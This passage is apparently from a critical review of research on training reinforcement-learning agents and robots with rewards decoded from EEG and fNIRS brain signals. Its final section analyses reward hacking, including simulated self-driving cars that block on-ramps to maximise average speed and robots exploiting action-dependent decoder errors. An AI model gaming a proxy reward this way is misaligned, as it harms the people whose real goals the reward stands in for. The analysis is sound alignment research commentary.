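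A decoder trained on one game also worked on another without adjustment. For a decoder trained on Catch and tested on Maze, the poster gives 91 per cent, which would mean that it did better than one trained on Maze itself. The group's full paper gives 81 per cent, which is more plausible. The transfer between games suggests that the decoder had learned something more general than a reaction to the pictures in one game. But all three games involve moving step by step over a grid, and Agarwal and colleagues list other kinds of game as future work.

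The researchers compared two ways of turning the responses into reward. In the first, which they call "full access", the agent receives a brain response for every move during training. A person would have to watch for about 42 hours to label 100,000 moves at 1.5 seconds each, and the poster describes the method as impractical.

The alternative is to collect all the responses before training begins. People watch a small set of example games, and the decoder labels each move. The program uses these labels to learn an auxiliary reward function, a formula that estimates how a viewer would respond to any move. The agent then trains on this formula with nobody watching. This method cut the number of brain responses needed by about 76 per cent, and the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without human feedback, averaged over the five participants.

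The EEG was therefore recorded live, but in the practical version of the method the agent trained afterwards and never received anyone's response to its own new moves. If it discovered a strategy that did not appear in the example games, the formula could give only an estimate of how a viewer would respond. A viewer who changed her mind after the recording could not influence the agent. Agarwal and colleagues report the same speed-up of 2.25 for full access, but this result probably did not come from people watching entire training runs, because that would take so long.

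The viewers' brain responses sped up the agent's learning but contributed little to what it learned to do. The rules of each game already defined winning, and the researchers measured success as the share of the last 32 games that the agent won. An agent without EEG data could learn the same games, only more slowly.

### Imagined movement combined with error responses

Recent work tries to use brain signals for the command as well as the feedback. Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, propose an interface in which the user imagines moving her left or right hand. An agent interprets the resulting EEG as a command and carries it out. If her EEG then shows an ErrP, the agent receives a reward of 0 instead of 1.

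The aim is an interface that recalibrates itself. A user's EEG changes as her mental state changes or the electrodes shift, so an interface that worked in the morning may misclassify her signals by the afternoon. It could use her error responses to keep correcting itself without a new calibration session.

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tested only the learning algorithms and did so offline. One trial at a time, they presented the agents with public recordings of nine people imagining hand movements on cue. They based each reward on the known correct answer, as if a perfect decoder had detected an ErrP after every mistake. The agents learned to interpret most people's imagined movements, but performed close to chance for two of the nine.

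The learning used no actual error responses. When there are only two commands, as with the exoskeleton that could only move or rest, a perfect error signal also reveals the correct command. The result shows that the algorithm can learn to interpret imagined movement when it receives reliable feedback on its answers, but not that a person's brain responses are reliable enough to provide that feedback.

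Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also recorded people playing a version of the video game Snake, in which the player steers a snake towards a piece of fruit. Participants imagined hand movements to steer the snake along a dotted path. They believed they were in control, but the snake moved automatically, and the game was programmed to turn it the wrong way in 5 per cent of trials. In the 21 people whose data the researchers analysed, these wrong turns produced a clear average ErrP. This result is useful because the game was faster than most such tasks and its errors were much rarer than the usual 20 to 30 per cent.

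However, the researchers did not use these ErrPs as rewards either. They again gave the agent perfect labels, and they tested it only on data from eight people whose EEG showed some difference between imagining the left hand and the right. Even so, the agent did not perform very well for most of them. The best result came from a pilot participant whose data the researchers had used to design the analysis. The main reason for building the agent was to keep up with gradual changes in the EEG, but the test could not show whether it did, because the researchers shuffled each person's trials before training and so mixed early recordings with late ones.

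The dotted path determined the correct turn throughout. If a player had decided to take the snake somewhere else, the snake would still have followed the dots, and the researchers would have labelled her imagined movement according to the path. They leave live testing and tests with an imperfect error signal to future work.

Work with fNIRS, which measures changes in blood oxygen, is at a similar stage. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2026) describes models that use these measurements to estimate how far an agent's action was from a set of near-optimal actions, and presents them as groundwork for future training. Adding a small amount of data from a new person improved the models considerably. The agent's actions were again compared with near-optimal ones rather than judged by the viewer's own opinion.

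### Whose answer the agents learned

Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis suggested in a 2022 review that ErrPs could help where the right behaviour differs from person to person. Most of these experiments could not test that, because the right behaviour was the same for everyone or the researchers had chosen it.

| Study | What determined the correct action | Could the participant choose another goal? | When the agent learned |
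|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues, 2010 | A destination the participant picked | Yes, another destination | Live |
| Iturrate and colleagues, 2015 | A target the researchers set | No | Live |
| Zander and colleagues, 2016 | A target marked on the grid | No | Live |
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 (real arm) | The participant's gesture, with a fixed meaning | Another command, but not another meaning | Live |
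| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | The same, with a fourth gesture added on instruction | Another command, but not another meaning | Live |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The rules of the game | No | Mostly from earlier responses |
| Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, 2025 | A cue or a dotted path | No | Offline, with perfect labels |

"No" in the table means that an agent that followed the participant's own wish would have been counted as failing. The 2010 experiment gave participants the most say over the outcome, but only two people took part. The wine-glass study by Batzianoulis and colleagues (2021) left more room for personal standards, but asked all participants to judge the same thing.

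In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of learning from brain signals, Poole and Lee (2021) distinguish two problems that human feedback might solve. They use "aptitude" for an agent's ability to learn a task, including how quickly, and "alignment" for learning to behave as a human intends. Learning faster is a gain in aptitude, but it is also a gain in alignment only if the researchers score the agent on the goal that the person intends.

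Suppose two people watch a program play Maze. One hopes it will find the exit, while the other finds the game dull and would rather see it explore the dead ends. Both understand that the exit is the goal and notice when the program turns away from it. If their brains respond to departures from the game's goal, the program receives the same rewards from both and learns equally fast, so an experimenter could not tell from its success that they wanted different things.

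Feedback can speed up learning even if its source has no wishes. A short program that measures the distance to the exit could penalise every wrong turn, probably more accurately than an EEG decoder. If it made the agent learn ten times as fast, nobody would conclude that the agent had discovered what the program values. The speed-up from EEG shows that a decoder can extract useful information about which moves depart from the target, which is a real achievement given how noisy a single response is. But the person may know what the target is without wanting the agent to reach it.

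The gesture experiments provide somewhat stronger evidence, because the arm could not have inferred a participant's command from the rules of a game. It had to learn how to carry out her choice. But she expressed that choice through a gesture, and her brain response showed only whether the arm had interpreted the gesture correctly. An agent that learned a goal from brain responses alone would provide better evidence.

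### Testing the agent on a private goal

Researchers could test this by hiding the goal from everyone except the participant. For example, she could choose one of eight small objects placed around a table to take home, write down her choice and seal it in an envelope. The robot arm would then move around the table step by step, with her decoded brain responses as its only reward. It would hand her an object after a fixed number of moves, and the researchers would open the envelope only after that.

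The decoder would have to be trained on a different task, such as watching a cursor miss a target, so that its training could not reveal the participant's choice. With eight objects, an arm that chose at random would hand over the right one to about three participants out of 24. If the arm did much better than that, the brain responses must have carried information about a goal that the researchers did not set or know.

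An experiment could separate what participants want from what they expect by having the arm first visit one randomly selected object repeatedly. Most participants would not have chosen that object, so they would come to expect the arm to go there without wanting it to. Training would then keep the arm on its familiar route if the decoder mainly detected surprise, but would teach it to go to the chosen object instead if the decoder detected a missed goal.

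The researchers could also tell some participants that the arm is supposed to reach, for example, the blue cup, while still letting each participant keep the object she chose if the arm delivers it. Where the arm ends up would show whether its reward had followed the instructions she was given or her own interest. In another session, she could privately switch to a different object halfway through and record when she did. The arm would then have to abandon a goal it had already learned, which the gesture experiments never required.

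People tend to look at what they want, and their eye movements leave traces in the EEG, so an arm might find the right object by following those traces, without any error response. Participants should keep their eyes on the gripper, and the researchers should check how well an arm does when it learns from the eye signals alone.

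## Simulations that train agents on recorded brain data

A simulated robot may need hundreds of thousands of steps to learn, more than anyone could watch, so some researchers train it on brain data recorded beforehand. The strongest claims of human alignment come from Korea University, where a simulated robot arm learned from the EEG of people who had never seen it but had watched a different robot in another laboratory years earlier.

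### A simulated arm with a brain-derived reward

In their 2025 study of human-robot alignment, Kim and colleagues (not the group that ran the gesture experiments) had the robot arm pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot. On the way, it had to avoid a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread.

The researchers started with existing EEG recordings from twelve people. For each person, they trained EEGNet, a small neural network for classifying EEG, on the recordings of the other eleven. The network takes a two-second stretch of EEG and estimates p, the probability that it contains an ErrP. The neural part of the reward was:

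r = 1 − p

The rest covered success and collisions. Soft Actor-Critic, the learning algorithm, stores past steps so it can learn from them repeatedly, and keeps some randomness in the arm's movements so the arm continues to explore.

Kim and colleagues compared this arm with two others. One had a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions. The other had an engineered reward, which also paid the arm for staying close to an ideal path. Each arm trained for 150,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the training with five random starting points. These are the results for the last third of training, with the spread after each average:

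| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.60 ± 0.29 | 0.52 ± 0.17 |
| Brain-derived | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| Engineered | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.74 ± 0.24 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues call the brain-derived and engineered rewards comparable, but this overstates their similarity, since the arm failed in 61 per cent of attempts with one and 46 per cent with the other. The spreads are also very large. A spread of 0.45 suggests that most arms either learned the task well or hardly learned it at all, because the spread would be 0.50 if half of all arms always succeeded and half always failed.

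The gain over the sparse reward is more impressive. Something in the added reward seems to have helped the arm, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether it was information from the brain data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, gives the same method and figures. It is a longer account of this experiment, not a replication.

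### How much weight to give the brain signal

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same source of EEG and a similar simulated task, but trained the arm for 250,000 steps. They also changed the formula:

r_brain = 0.5 − p

r_total = r_task + α × r_brain

Here r_task is the sparse reward, and α sets the weight of the brain signal. The signal raises the arm's reward when p is below 0.5 and lowers it when p is above 0.5. For example, with α at 0.3, a p of 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.12.

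| Weight (α) | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

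The arm succeeded most often when the brain signal had a weight of 0.3. At 0.5, it succeeded less often than it did without any brain signal, but it also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavily weighted signal makes the arm cautious, which might suit tasks where safety matters most.

They also conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but the table doesn't support this. Collisions rose at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and fell only at 0.3 and 0.5. Even the lowest figure may reflect a few bad runs. If 66 attempts had no collisions and a 67th had 124, the average and spread would almost exactly match the last row.

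The success rates are also uncertain, because Kim and colleagues do not say how many training runs each row summarises. If there were five, the rise from 0.22 to 0.37 would equal less than one additional run in which the arm learned the task. Their stronger evidence comes from a further test at a weight of 0.3, with five runs for each of the twelve participants' decoders. The arm learned faster than with the sparse reward for nearly every participant's decoder.

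The sparse reward produced a success rate of 0.22 here but 0.00 in the earlier alignment study, presumably because the arm trained for longer here. The paper notes that an arm with a sparse reward eventually learns the task, so the earlier result of zero depended partly on when training stopped.

The best weight also differed between the two studies. In the alignment study, which tested 0.1 (described as the default), 0.4 and 0.7, the arm learned fastest and earned the highest returns at 0.7. In the later study, performance had already collapsed at 0.5. The formulas differ only by a constant, because 1 − p equals 0.5 plus (0.5 − p), but a constant bonus at every step may change the arm's incentive to finish. The length of training also differed, so designers can't take a weight from either study and use it elsewhere.

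### What the twelve people had watched

The EEG data came from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018). At the Technical University of Munich, participants sat facing a screen, and a NAO, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, crouched in front of it. When a white square appeared on the left, on the right or at the top of the screen, participants pressed the matching arrow key as quickly as they could. The robot then turned its head towards the square or away from it. In another session, a cursor on the screen moved instead of the robot's head.

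An error was a turn away from the square. The researchers programmed errors to happen at random after correct key presses, in 20 per cent of trials in half the blocks and 50 per cent in the others. Varying the rate is useful because it meant errors were not always rare, although they made up only about a third of all trials.

The robot turned its head but did not carry anything or steer around obstacles. Someone who likes a robot to keep well away from a bottle would have seen the same wrong turn as someone who doesn't care. The recordings could show how their brains responded when the robot turned away from an assigned direction, but they contain no responses to a robot arm's path around a bottle.

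Ehrlich and Cheng recruited thirteen people and analysed eleven, after excluding one whose data were corrupted and another who was taking medication. Kim and colleagues report twelve participants and do not explain the difference.

The display also gave the decoder an easier cue than the head movement, a coloured frame that appeared around the square about 330 milliseconds after the robot's head began to turn. The frame lasted 300 milliseconds and was green if the robot was right and red if it was wrong. The two-second stretches of recording that Kim and colleagues used in the alignment study include the response to this frame, so their decoders could have learned partly to distinguish red from green.

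That might help explain their high accuracy. In the alignment study, accuracy was usually between 70 and 90 per cent, even though each decoder was trained on other people's data. Ehrlich and Cheng averaged 69 per cent for the robot with decoders trained on each user's own data, using EEG from 100 to 600 milliseconds after the head began to turn. A better network or the way the researchers counted trials could also explain the improvement. About two-thirds of the trials contained no error, so without balancing the two classes, a program that always answered "no error" would score about 67 per cent.

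### Matching recordings to the arm's actions

Suppose the simulated arm swings towards the bottle. It can learn from the reward for that movement only if the reward is lower than it would be for a good movement. Nobody was watching the arm, so the program had to base the reward on a recording of someone watching the NAO's head.

Kim and colleagues do not explain in either paper how they chose a recording for each action. In the alignment study, they mention feeding "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder from a buffer, and in the later paper they write that the epochs were "streamed sequentially". Each participant in the original experiment completed 500 trials with the robot. If every step of the simulation used a recording of one of these trials, the program would have played each recording about 500 times over 250,000 steps.

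The program may have played the recordings in order. The arm could then reach correctly for the can and lose reward because the next recording showed a response to a wrong head turn. Over many steps, good and bad movements would earn the same average reward from the brain signal.

Alternatively, the program may have first used a rule, such as distance from an expert's path, to classify each movement as good or bad, then picked an error recording after a bad movement and a correct-trial recording after a good one. If the decoder gave error recordings an average p of 0.7 and correct-trial recordings 0.3, good movements would receive an average reward of 0.7 and bad ones 0.3. The arm could learn from that difference, but its information about the path would come from the rule, and the decoder could only make that information less accurate.

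Some of the results suggest that a rule linked the recordings to what the arm was doing. In the alignment study, Kim and colleagues report that more accurate decoders generally led to higher returns. Decoder accuracy should make little difference if the recordings are unrelated to the arm's behavior. A rise in success from 0.00 to 0.39 would also be surprising with an unrelated reward, but it would be possible, because even a meaningless bonus can change how an agent explores.

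A shuffled-signal control would help show whether the arm's gain came from feedback about its actions. The researchers would assign the same decoded rewards to the arm's actions in random order, which would preserve the rewards' average and spread but remove any connection to the quality of the movements. If the arm trained this way also succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts, the original gain could not have come from feedback about its actions, but if it never succeeded, that connection must have mattered.

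That still wouldn't show that the EEG was the source of the information. To test this, the researchers could replace the EEG with a program that applies the same rule and is wrong as often as the decoder. If the arm learned equally well, the brain recordings would have contributed only noise. Neither paper reports either control, though both would need only computer time.

If there was a rule, the simulations would not show that the arm had learned what any of the twelve participants wanted, but they would still show engineers how accurate a decoder needs to be before an arm can learn from it.

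### Scoring alignment against an expert path

Kim and colleagues argue in the alignment study that people typically prefer a robot to leave some space around obstacles, even if its path is longer. They say the arm with the brain-derived reward took less efficient paths than the one with the engineered reward because it was following the user's implicit preferences.

However, the study measured performance by success, collisions and comparison with a predefined expert path. The participants did not choose this path, and the study reports no ratings of the trained arm from anyone. These measures can't distinguish a considerate detour from a clumsy movement, since either makes a path less efficient. The arm trained with the sparse reward was just as inefficient, and it never completed the task.

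The arm with the brain-derived reward stayed closer to the expert path than the one with the sparse reward, with a deviation of 0.45 against 0.52 at the end of training. But its deviation was already 0.48 in the first third of training, when the arm succeeded in only 2 per cent of attempts. Closeness to the path is therefore a poor measure of how well the arm did its job, and an even poorer one of whether it suited a particular person. A direct test would be to show people the arms' paths, without telling them which reward had produced each one, and ask which they preferred.

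### Moving a decoder to a new task

A decoder for a kitchen robot would have to work on the user's responses to that robot. The Korean simulations did not test whether a decoder transfers to a new setting, because the recordings used as feedback came from the same experiment as the decoder's training data. Ehrlich and Cheng did test transfer, but across a much smaller change than the move to a kitchen robot. They trained a decoder on each person's responses to the cursor and applied it to the same person's responses to the robot, and vice versa. The key presses, targets and definition of an error were the same in both tasks.

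| Trained on | Tested on | Overall accuracy | Errors detected | Correct actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor | 90.6% | 87.3% | 92.2% |
| Robot | Robot | 69.0% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Cursor | Robot | 68.3% | 34.9% | 86.4% |
| Robot | Cursor | 73.1% | 70.3% | 74.7% |

When the decoder was trained on the cursor task, its overall accuracy on the robot hardly changed, but the share of errors it detected fell by almost half. An agent that treated every undetected error as approval would have been rewarded for about two-thirds of its mistakes. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against moving a decoder to another task without recalibrating it.

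Some of the lost accuracy may be easy to recover. The decoder trained on the cursor still scored a randomly chosen robot error higher than a randomly chosen correct action about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a decoder trained on the robot. It could still rank the trials fairly well, but its threshold for labelling an action an error was wrong for the new task. A few labelled examples from that task might be enough to correct the threshold.

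The waveforms in the two tasks also had a similar shape, with a correlation of 0.70, although the response to the robot was weaker. The decoder transferred better for people whose two waveforms were more alike. This fits the earlier finding that decoders could transfer between three simple grid games.

A robot arm reaching around a bottle is a bigger change, because a smooth reach lacks the clear starting point of a head turn and an error means "too close" rather than "the wrong direction". Results from the cursor and the NAO don't show how much accuracy a decoder would lose on the arm.

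### Recordings of people watching the agent itself

Researchers at Tufts University avoided the matching problem by recording each agent's actions together with the brain activity of the person watching or controlling it. They used fNIRS over the front of the brain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* covers 25 people and three tasks: moving a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander and flying a bird between pipes in Flappy Bird.

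When participants only watched, the agent started with near-optimal actions and then began to fail. The arm might move smoothly to the wrong place, or jerk about and drop the cube. The researchers labelled everything after the failures began as poor performance. This labelling suits fNIRS because the blood-oxygen response lags several seconds behind events, so a brief mistake would be hard to locate.

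For the models that estimate how poor an action was, they compared the agent's action a with the choices of ten near-optimal policies in the same situation:

E = average distance between a and the ten policies' actions

For the robot arm, this is the straight-line distance between lists of movement commands. A low E means the agent did roughly what the ten policies would have done.

The decoders distinguished good from poor performance with an average F1 score of 67 per cent. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into one number, and chance here was 50 per cent. On people whose data the decoder had not seen, the scores for the six conditions ranged from 44 to 54 per cent, which is around chance. After the researchers added a fifth of the new person's data, the scores ranged from 52 to 57 per cent, which is still a very weak signal for training a robot.

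The difference between people in the training set and new people was even larger when the models predicted E. In the watching conditions, the models explained about 77 per cent of the variation in E for people in the training set. For new people, the best result after adding some of their own data was about 23 per cent. Part of the high score may come from the researchers dividing each recording into overlapping windows. Two six-second windows that start a second apart share five seconds of data. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, a model can score well because most of the test window was also in its training data.

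*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same project, found that most models also transferred poorly between tasks, so measuring brain activity in a different way doesn't remove the need for calibration.

In July 2026, the group used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* describes how they gave the arm the recorded steps of the robot that participants had watched or steered, together with the decoder's judgement of each step. They tried three ways of using that judgement:

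| What the decoder's judgement changed | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| The reward for the step | Little or none |
| How often the arm replayed the step during training | A modest improvement |
| The arm's estimate of the total future reward from the action (its Q-value) | The largest improvement |

The arm benefited most when it received the recordings at the start of training. Once it succeeded on more than about a fifth of attempts, the recordings no longer helped.

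The Tufts study found no effect on reward, whereas in the Korean study a neural reward raised success from 0.00 to 0.39. The Tufts arm may have gained less from an extra reward because it already learned from its failures. Its algorithm treats the place where the cube ended up as if that had been the goal, so even a failed attempt teaches the arm how to move a cube somewhere.

The Tufts researchers also ran a test similar to a shuffled-signal control. They randomly flipped some of the decoder's judgements, and the benefit from changing the Q-values shrank as they flipped more. This is good evidence that the arm was using the judgements, but weaker evidence that it was learning from brain activity, because the decoder appears to have trained on many of the same recordings it later judged. A decoder can partly memorise the labels of its training examples and pass them on to the arm. A stricter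 test would use only recordings from people whose data was not used to train the decoder, but the decoder's accuracy on such recordings was close to chance.

The paper acknowledges that the labels might not reflect what participants thought of the robot. It assumes that people judge an action as a near-optimal policy would. That assumption is plausible when the arm throws the cube across the table, but not when two safe ways of moving the cube differ only in style.

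### Predicting a driver's response from the road scene

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to train a network to predict the brain response from what the agent sees. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* does this for simulated driving. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds. They were told to reach the destination as fast as possible without a collision. The researchers kept data from 20 of the 32 participants and excluded the rest because of motion sickness or too little engagement with the task.

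The researchers measured each driver's brain response from the moment the car in front began to brake. They classed a response as high if the voltage swing exceeded 1.7 microvolts, partly because this threshold put half of the responses in each class. A small neural network then learned to predict the class from images of the road. When the self-driving agent trained, the network's estimate that a scene would produce a high response became a penalty:

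r_total = −(predicted probability of a high response) + other driving terms

The other terms covered collisions, standing idle and the gap to the car in front. The paper reports that the full system made the agent better at avoiding collisions in two driving scenarios.

The network evaluates the agent's own view of the road, so the penalty depends on the situation the agent is in. Once the network is trained, the researchers no longer need anyone to wear an EEG cap. The games experiments used a stored reward formula for much the same reason.

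The three projects used quite different signals, even though all of them present their work as a way to align machines with people:

| Project | What participants saw | What the decoder or network learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Korea University | A humanoid robot turning its head | Whether the head had turned away from the target |
| Tufts University | An agent doing the task, or their own attempt at it | How close the actions were to those of near-optimal policies |
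| The driving study | The car in front braking | Whether the driver's brain response would be large |

Of the three studies, only the driving study took its labels from participants' brain responses rather than from how well the robot or agent had performed. But a large response did not mean that a driver disapproved of anything the agent had done, because she was controlling her own car when the other car braked. According to the paper, surprising events can produce this kind of response even when they are irrelevant to the task. Drivers also had to react with the pedals, so preparing to brake could have contributed to the response.

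Avoiding scenes that would startle a driver is often sensible. But the neural penalty depends on the scene and not directly on the agent's choice, so it can also penalise an agent for a hazard it did not cause and is handling well. Showing that EEG improves on ordinary engineering would require the agent to outperform one penalised based on the distance and closing speed of the car in front, which a vehicle can measure with its own sensors.

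The network also learned from all 20 drivers together, so it would give the same penalty for the same view of the road whoever the passenger was. A nervous passenger might want a long gap, while someone late for a train might accept a much shorter one.

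## Theory of how a policy can exploit a decoded sign of approval

The simulations tested whether a decoded brain response helps an agent learn a task. They provide less evidence about what happens when training maximises that reward. A policy can earn a high decoded reward by doing what the user wants, or by moving in ways that happen not to trigger the decoder. Training favours whichever behaviour scores better, even if the agent has no intention to cheat.

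### The true objective and the decoded reward

Let R(s, a) be how much the user values the robot taking action a in situation s. The true objective, J(π, R), is the total value that policy π produces on average. The robot cannot measure R, so it receives a decoded reward, R̃, and training raises J(π, R̃). Reward hacking occurs when a change in the policy raises J(π, R̃) but lowers J(π, R).

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards "hackable" if they rank some two policies in opposite orders:

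J(π₁, R̃) > J(π₂, R̃), but J(π₁, R) < J(π₂, R)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic can, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A decoded reward has similar gaps wherever the user's brain doesn't respond to something she cares about.

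Skalse and colleagues proved that gaps of this kind are almost unavoidable. If the robot may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. To see why, suppose the decoder's scores match the user's preferences about which paths past the glass are best and worst. The user considers a third path as good as taking the best path 60 per cent of the time and the worst path otherwise, but the decoder scores it as highly as taking the best path 80 per cent of the time. A robot that takes the best path 70 per cent of the time and the worst path otherwise then does better than the third path by the user's standard but worse by the decoder's.

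This result shows that hacking can happen, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause it, since training may never reach the policies that the two rewards rank differently. Unhackable pairs of rewards also exist when the robot can choose from only a limited set of policies.

### Why a good correlation can break

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too strict to be useful, because almost every practical reward fails it. In their account, designers pick a proxy because it goes along with the goal in ordinary behaviour, so their definition requires the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated in the situations and actions that some base policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

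In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars regulated traffic that consisted mostly of human drivers. The goal was short journeys, and the proxy was average speed, which is correlated with short journeys in ordinary driving. When training maximised average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them never arrived. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal this problem.

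For a brain decoder, the base policy is the robot's behavior during the calibration session. Training then leads the robot to make movements that weren't in that session, and the decoder's accuracy wasn't measured on them.

### Random mistakes and mistakes that depend on the action

Random decoding mistakes are fairly harmless. Suppose a decoder detects 80 per cent of errors and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of correct movements, whatever the robot is doing. If a fraction e of the movements on some path are errors, the expected alarm rate is:

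0.8e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.6e

The alarm rate rises with e, so the path with the fewest errors still has the highest average reward. A path with 10 per cent errors triggers alarms on 26 per cent of movements, and a path with 30 per cent errors triggers them on 38 per cent. But the robot needs about four times as many trials to tell these two paths apart as it would with perfect labels.

The ranking can reverse if false alarms depend on the action. Perhaps a fast movement startles the user, or makes her eyes follow it:

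| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Movements that are errors | 10% | 30% |
| Errors detected | 80% | 80% |
| False alarms on correct movements | 40% | 10% |
| Total alarm rate | 44% | 31% |

The robot would learn to take the slow path, which has three times as many errors. In a test that used both paths equally often, the decoder would have been about 75 per cent accurate, which is respectable for this field. More data would only make the robot choose the wrong path more consistently.

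Rare errors cause a different difficulty, because false alarms can outnumber true ones. If the robot errs in 5 per cent of 1,000 movements, the original decoder detects 40 of the 50 errors and raises 190 false alarms, so only about 17 per cent of its alarms are true. An agent that averages many rewards can tolerate this, because the formula above still holds. A robot that stops or reverses after every alarm would be wrong to do so about five times out of six. Further improvement is also hard to detect, because eliminating the remaining errors lowers the alarm rate only from 23 to 20 per cent.

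### When surprise outweighs the goal

Laboratory experiments suggest that both a missed goal and an unexpected event can contribute to the response. In an invented example, suppose they add up like this:

p = 0.1 + 0.3 (if the action misses the goal) + 0.4 (if the user did not expect it)

Here p is the probability of a detected response, and the reward is 1 − p. The numbers are made up.

| Action | Probability of a response | Reward |
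|---|---|---|
| Right and expected | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong but expected | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Right but unexpected | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and unexpected | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In a calibration session where the robot usually acts correctly and errs without warning, only the top and bottom rows occur, so the decoded reward correlates perfectly with the goal. Once the robot has habits, the middle rows appear, and a predictable wrong action gets a higher decoded reward than an unfamiliar right one. Swapping the two weights would reverse that ranking, so it depends on which effect is larger for this user and this decoder. Existing experiments don't provide weights that designers could apply to a robot in someone's home.

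Habituation can also raise the reward without any improvement in the robot's behavior. The first time the robot brings coffee instead of tea, the user is surprised and the reward is 0.2. After a week of coffee she expects it, and the reward is 0.6. The reward would rise steadily, as if the robot were learning, although it made the same mistake every morning.

Surprise wears off right actions too, which may rescue the robot. Suppose the robot brings tea on a fraction x of mornings, and the user's surprise at either drink equals the fraction of mornings on which she gets the other one. The probability of a response is then:

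Tea: 0.1 + 0.4(1 − x)

Coffee: 0.4 + 0.4x

The two are equal when x is one-eighth. A robot that starts by bringing each drink half the time is above that point and will learn to bring tea. A robot that usually brings coffee and tries tea one morning in twenty is below it and will learn to go back to coffee. Bringing tea every day would earn it the most in the long run, but it would first have to get through a period of lower reward.

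### Feedback that depends on what the robot usually does

People's deliberate feedback also shifts with an agent's past behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, each dog either crossed the green squares (bad), took a detour (tolerable) or took the shortest permitted route (good). In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

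| Earlier behaviour | Average rating for the first step of the same detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Tolerable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen worse and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, and V(s) is the total if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage of a good action, Q(s, a) − V(s), shrinks to zero as the action becomes routine.

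Their participants moved a slider on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that brain responses behave in the same way. But the signed theory of the feedback-related negativity predicts something similar, because its prediction error, r − V, also compares an outcome with what the person had come to expect. This is a problem even if the response depends only on the user's own goal. If the robot always brings her the same drink, she comes to expect it, and her prediction error is zero whether the drink is right or wrong. An agent that maximises the total of this signal therefore has no lasting reason to prefer bringing the right drink.

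As a remedy, MacGlashan and colleagues propose COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as the advantage instead of as a reward to accumulate. It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, provided that the feedback matches the advantage.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. The researchers compared COACH with TAMER, an older method that learns a fixed value for each action from people's feedback. A robot using TAMER had learned to stay still when it saw a ball, after getting many quick rewards for doing so. When the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because the smaller reward had lowered its estimate of the value of staying still.

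Poole and Lee discuss COACH in their review of learning from brain signals, and it seems to suit a signed response better than ordinary reward does. But an ErrP decoder doesn't meet the requirements of COACH's proof. It estimates how likely an error was, but not how much better than usual a good action was. The user may not respond to later consequences, and her expectations may lag behind a policy that changes quickly. Any part of the response that comes from surprise alone doesn't measure advantage.

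### A reward for taking longer

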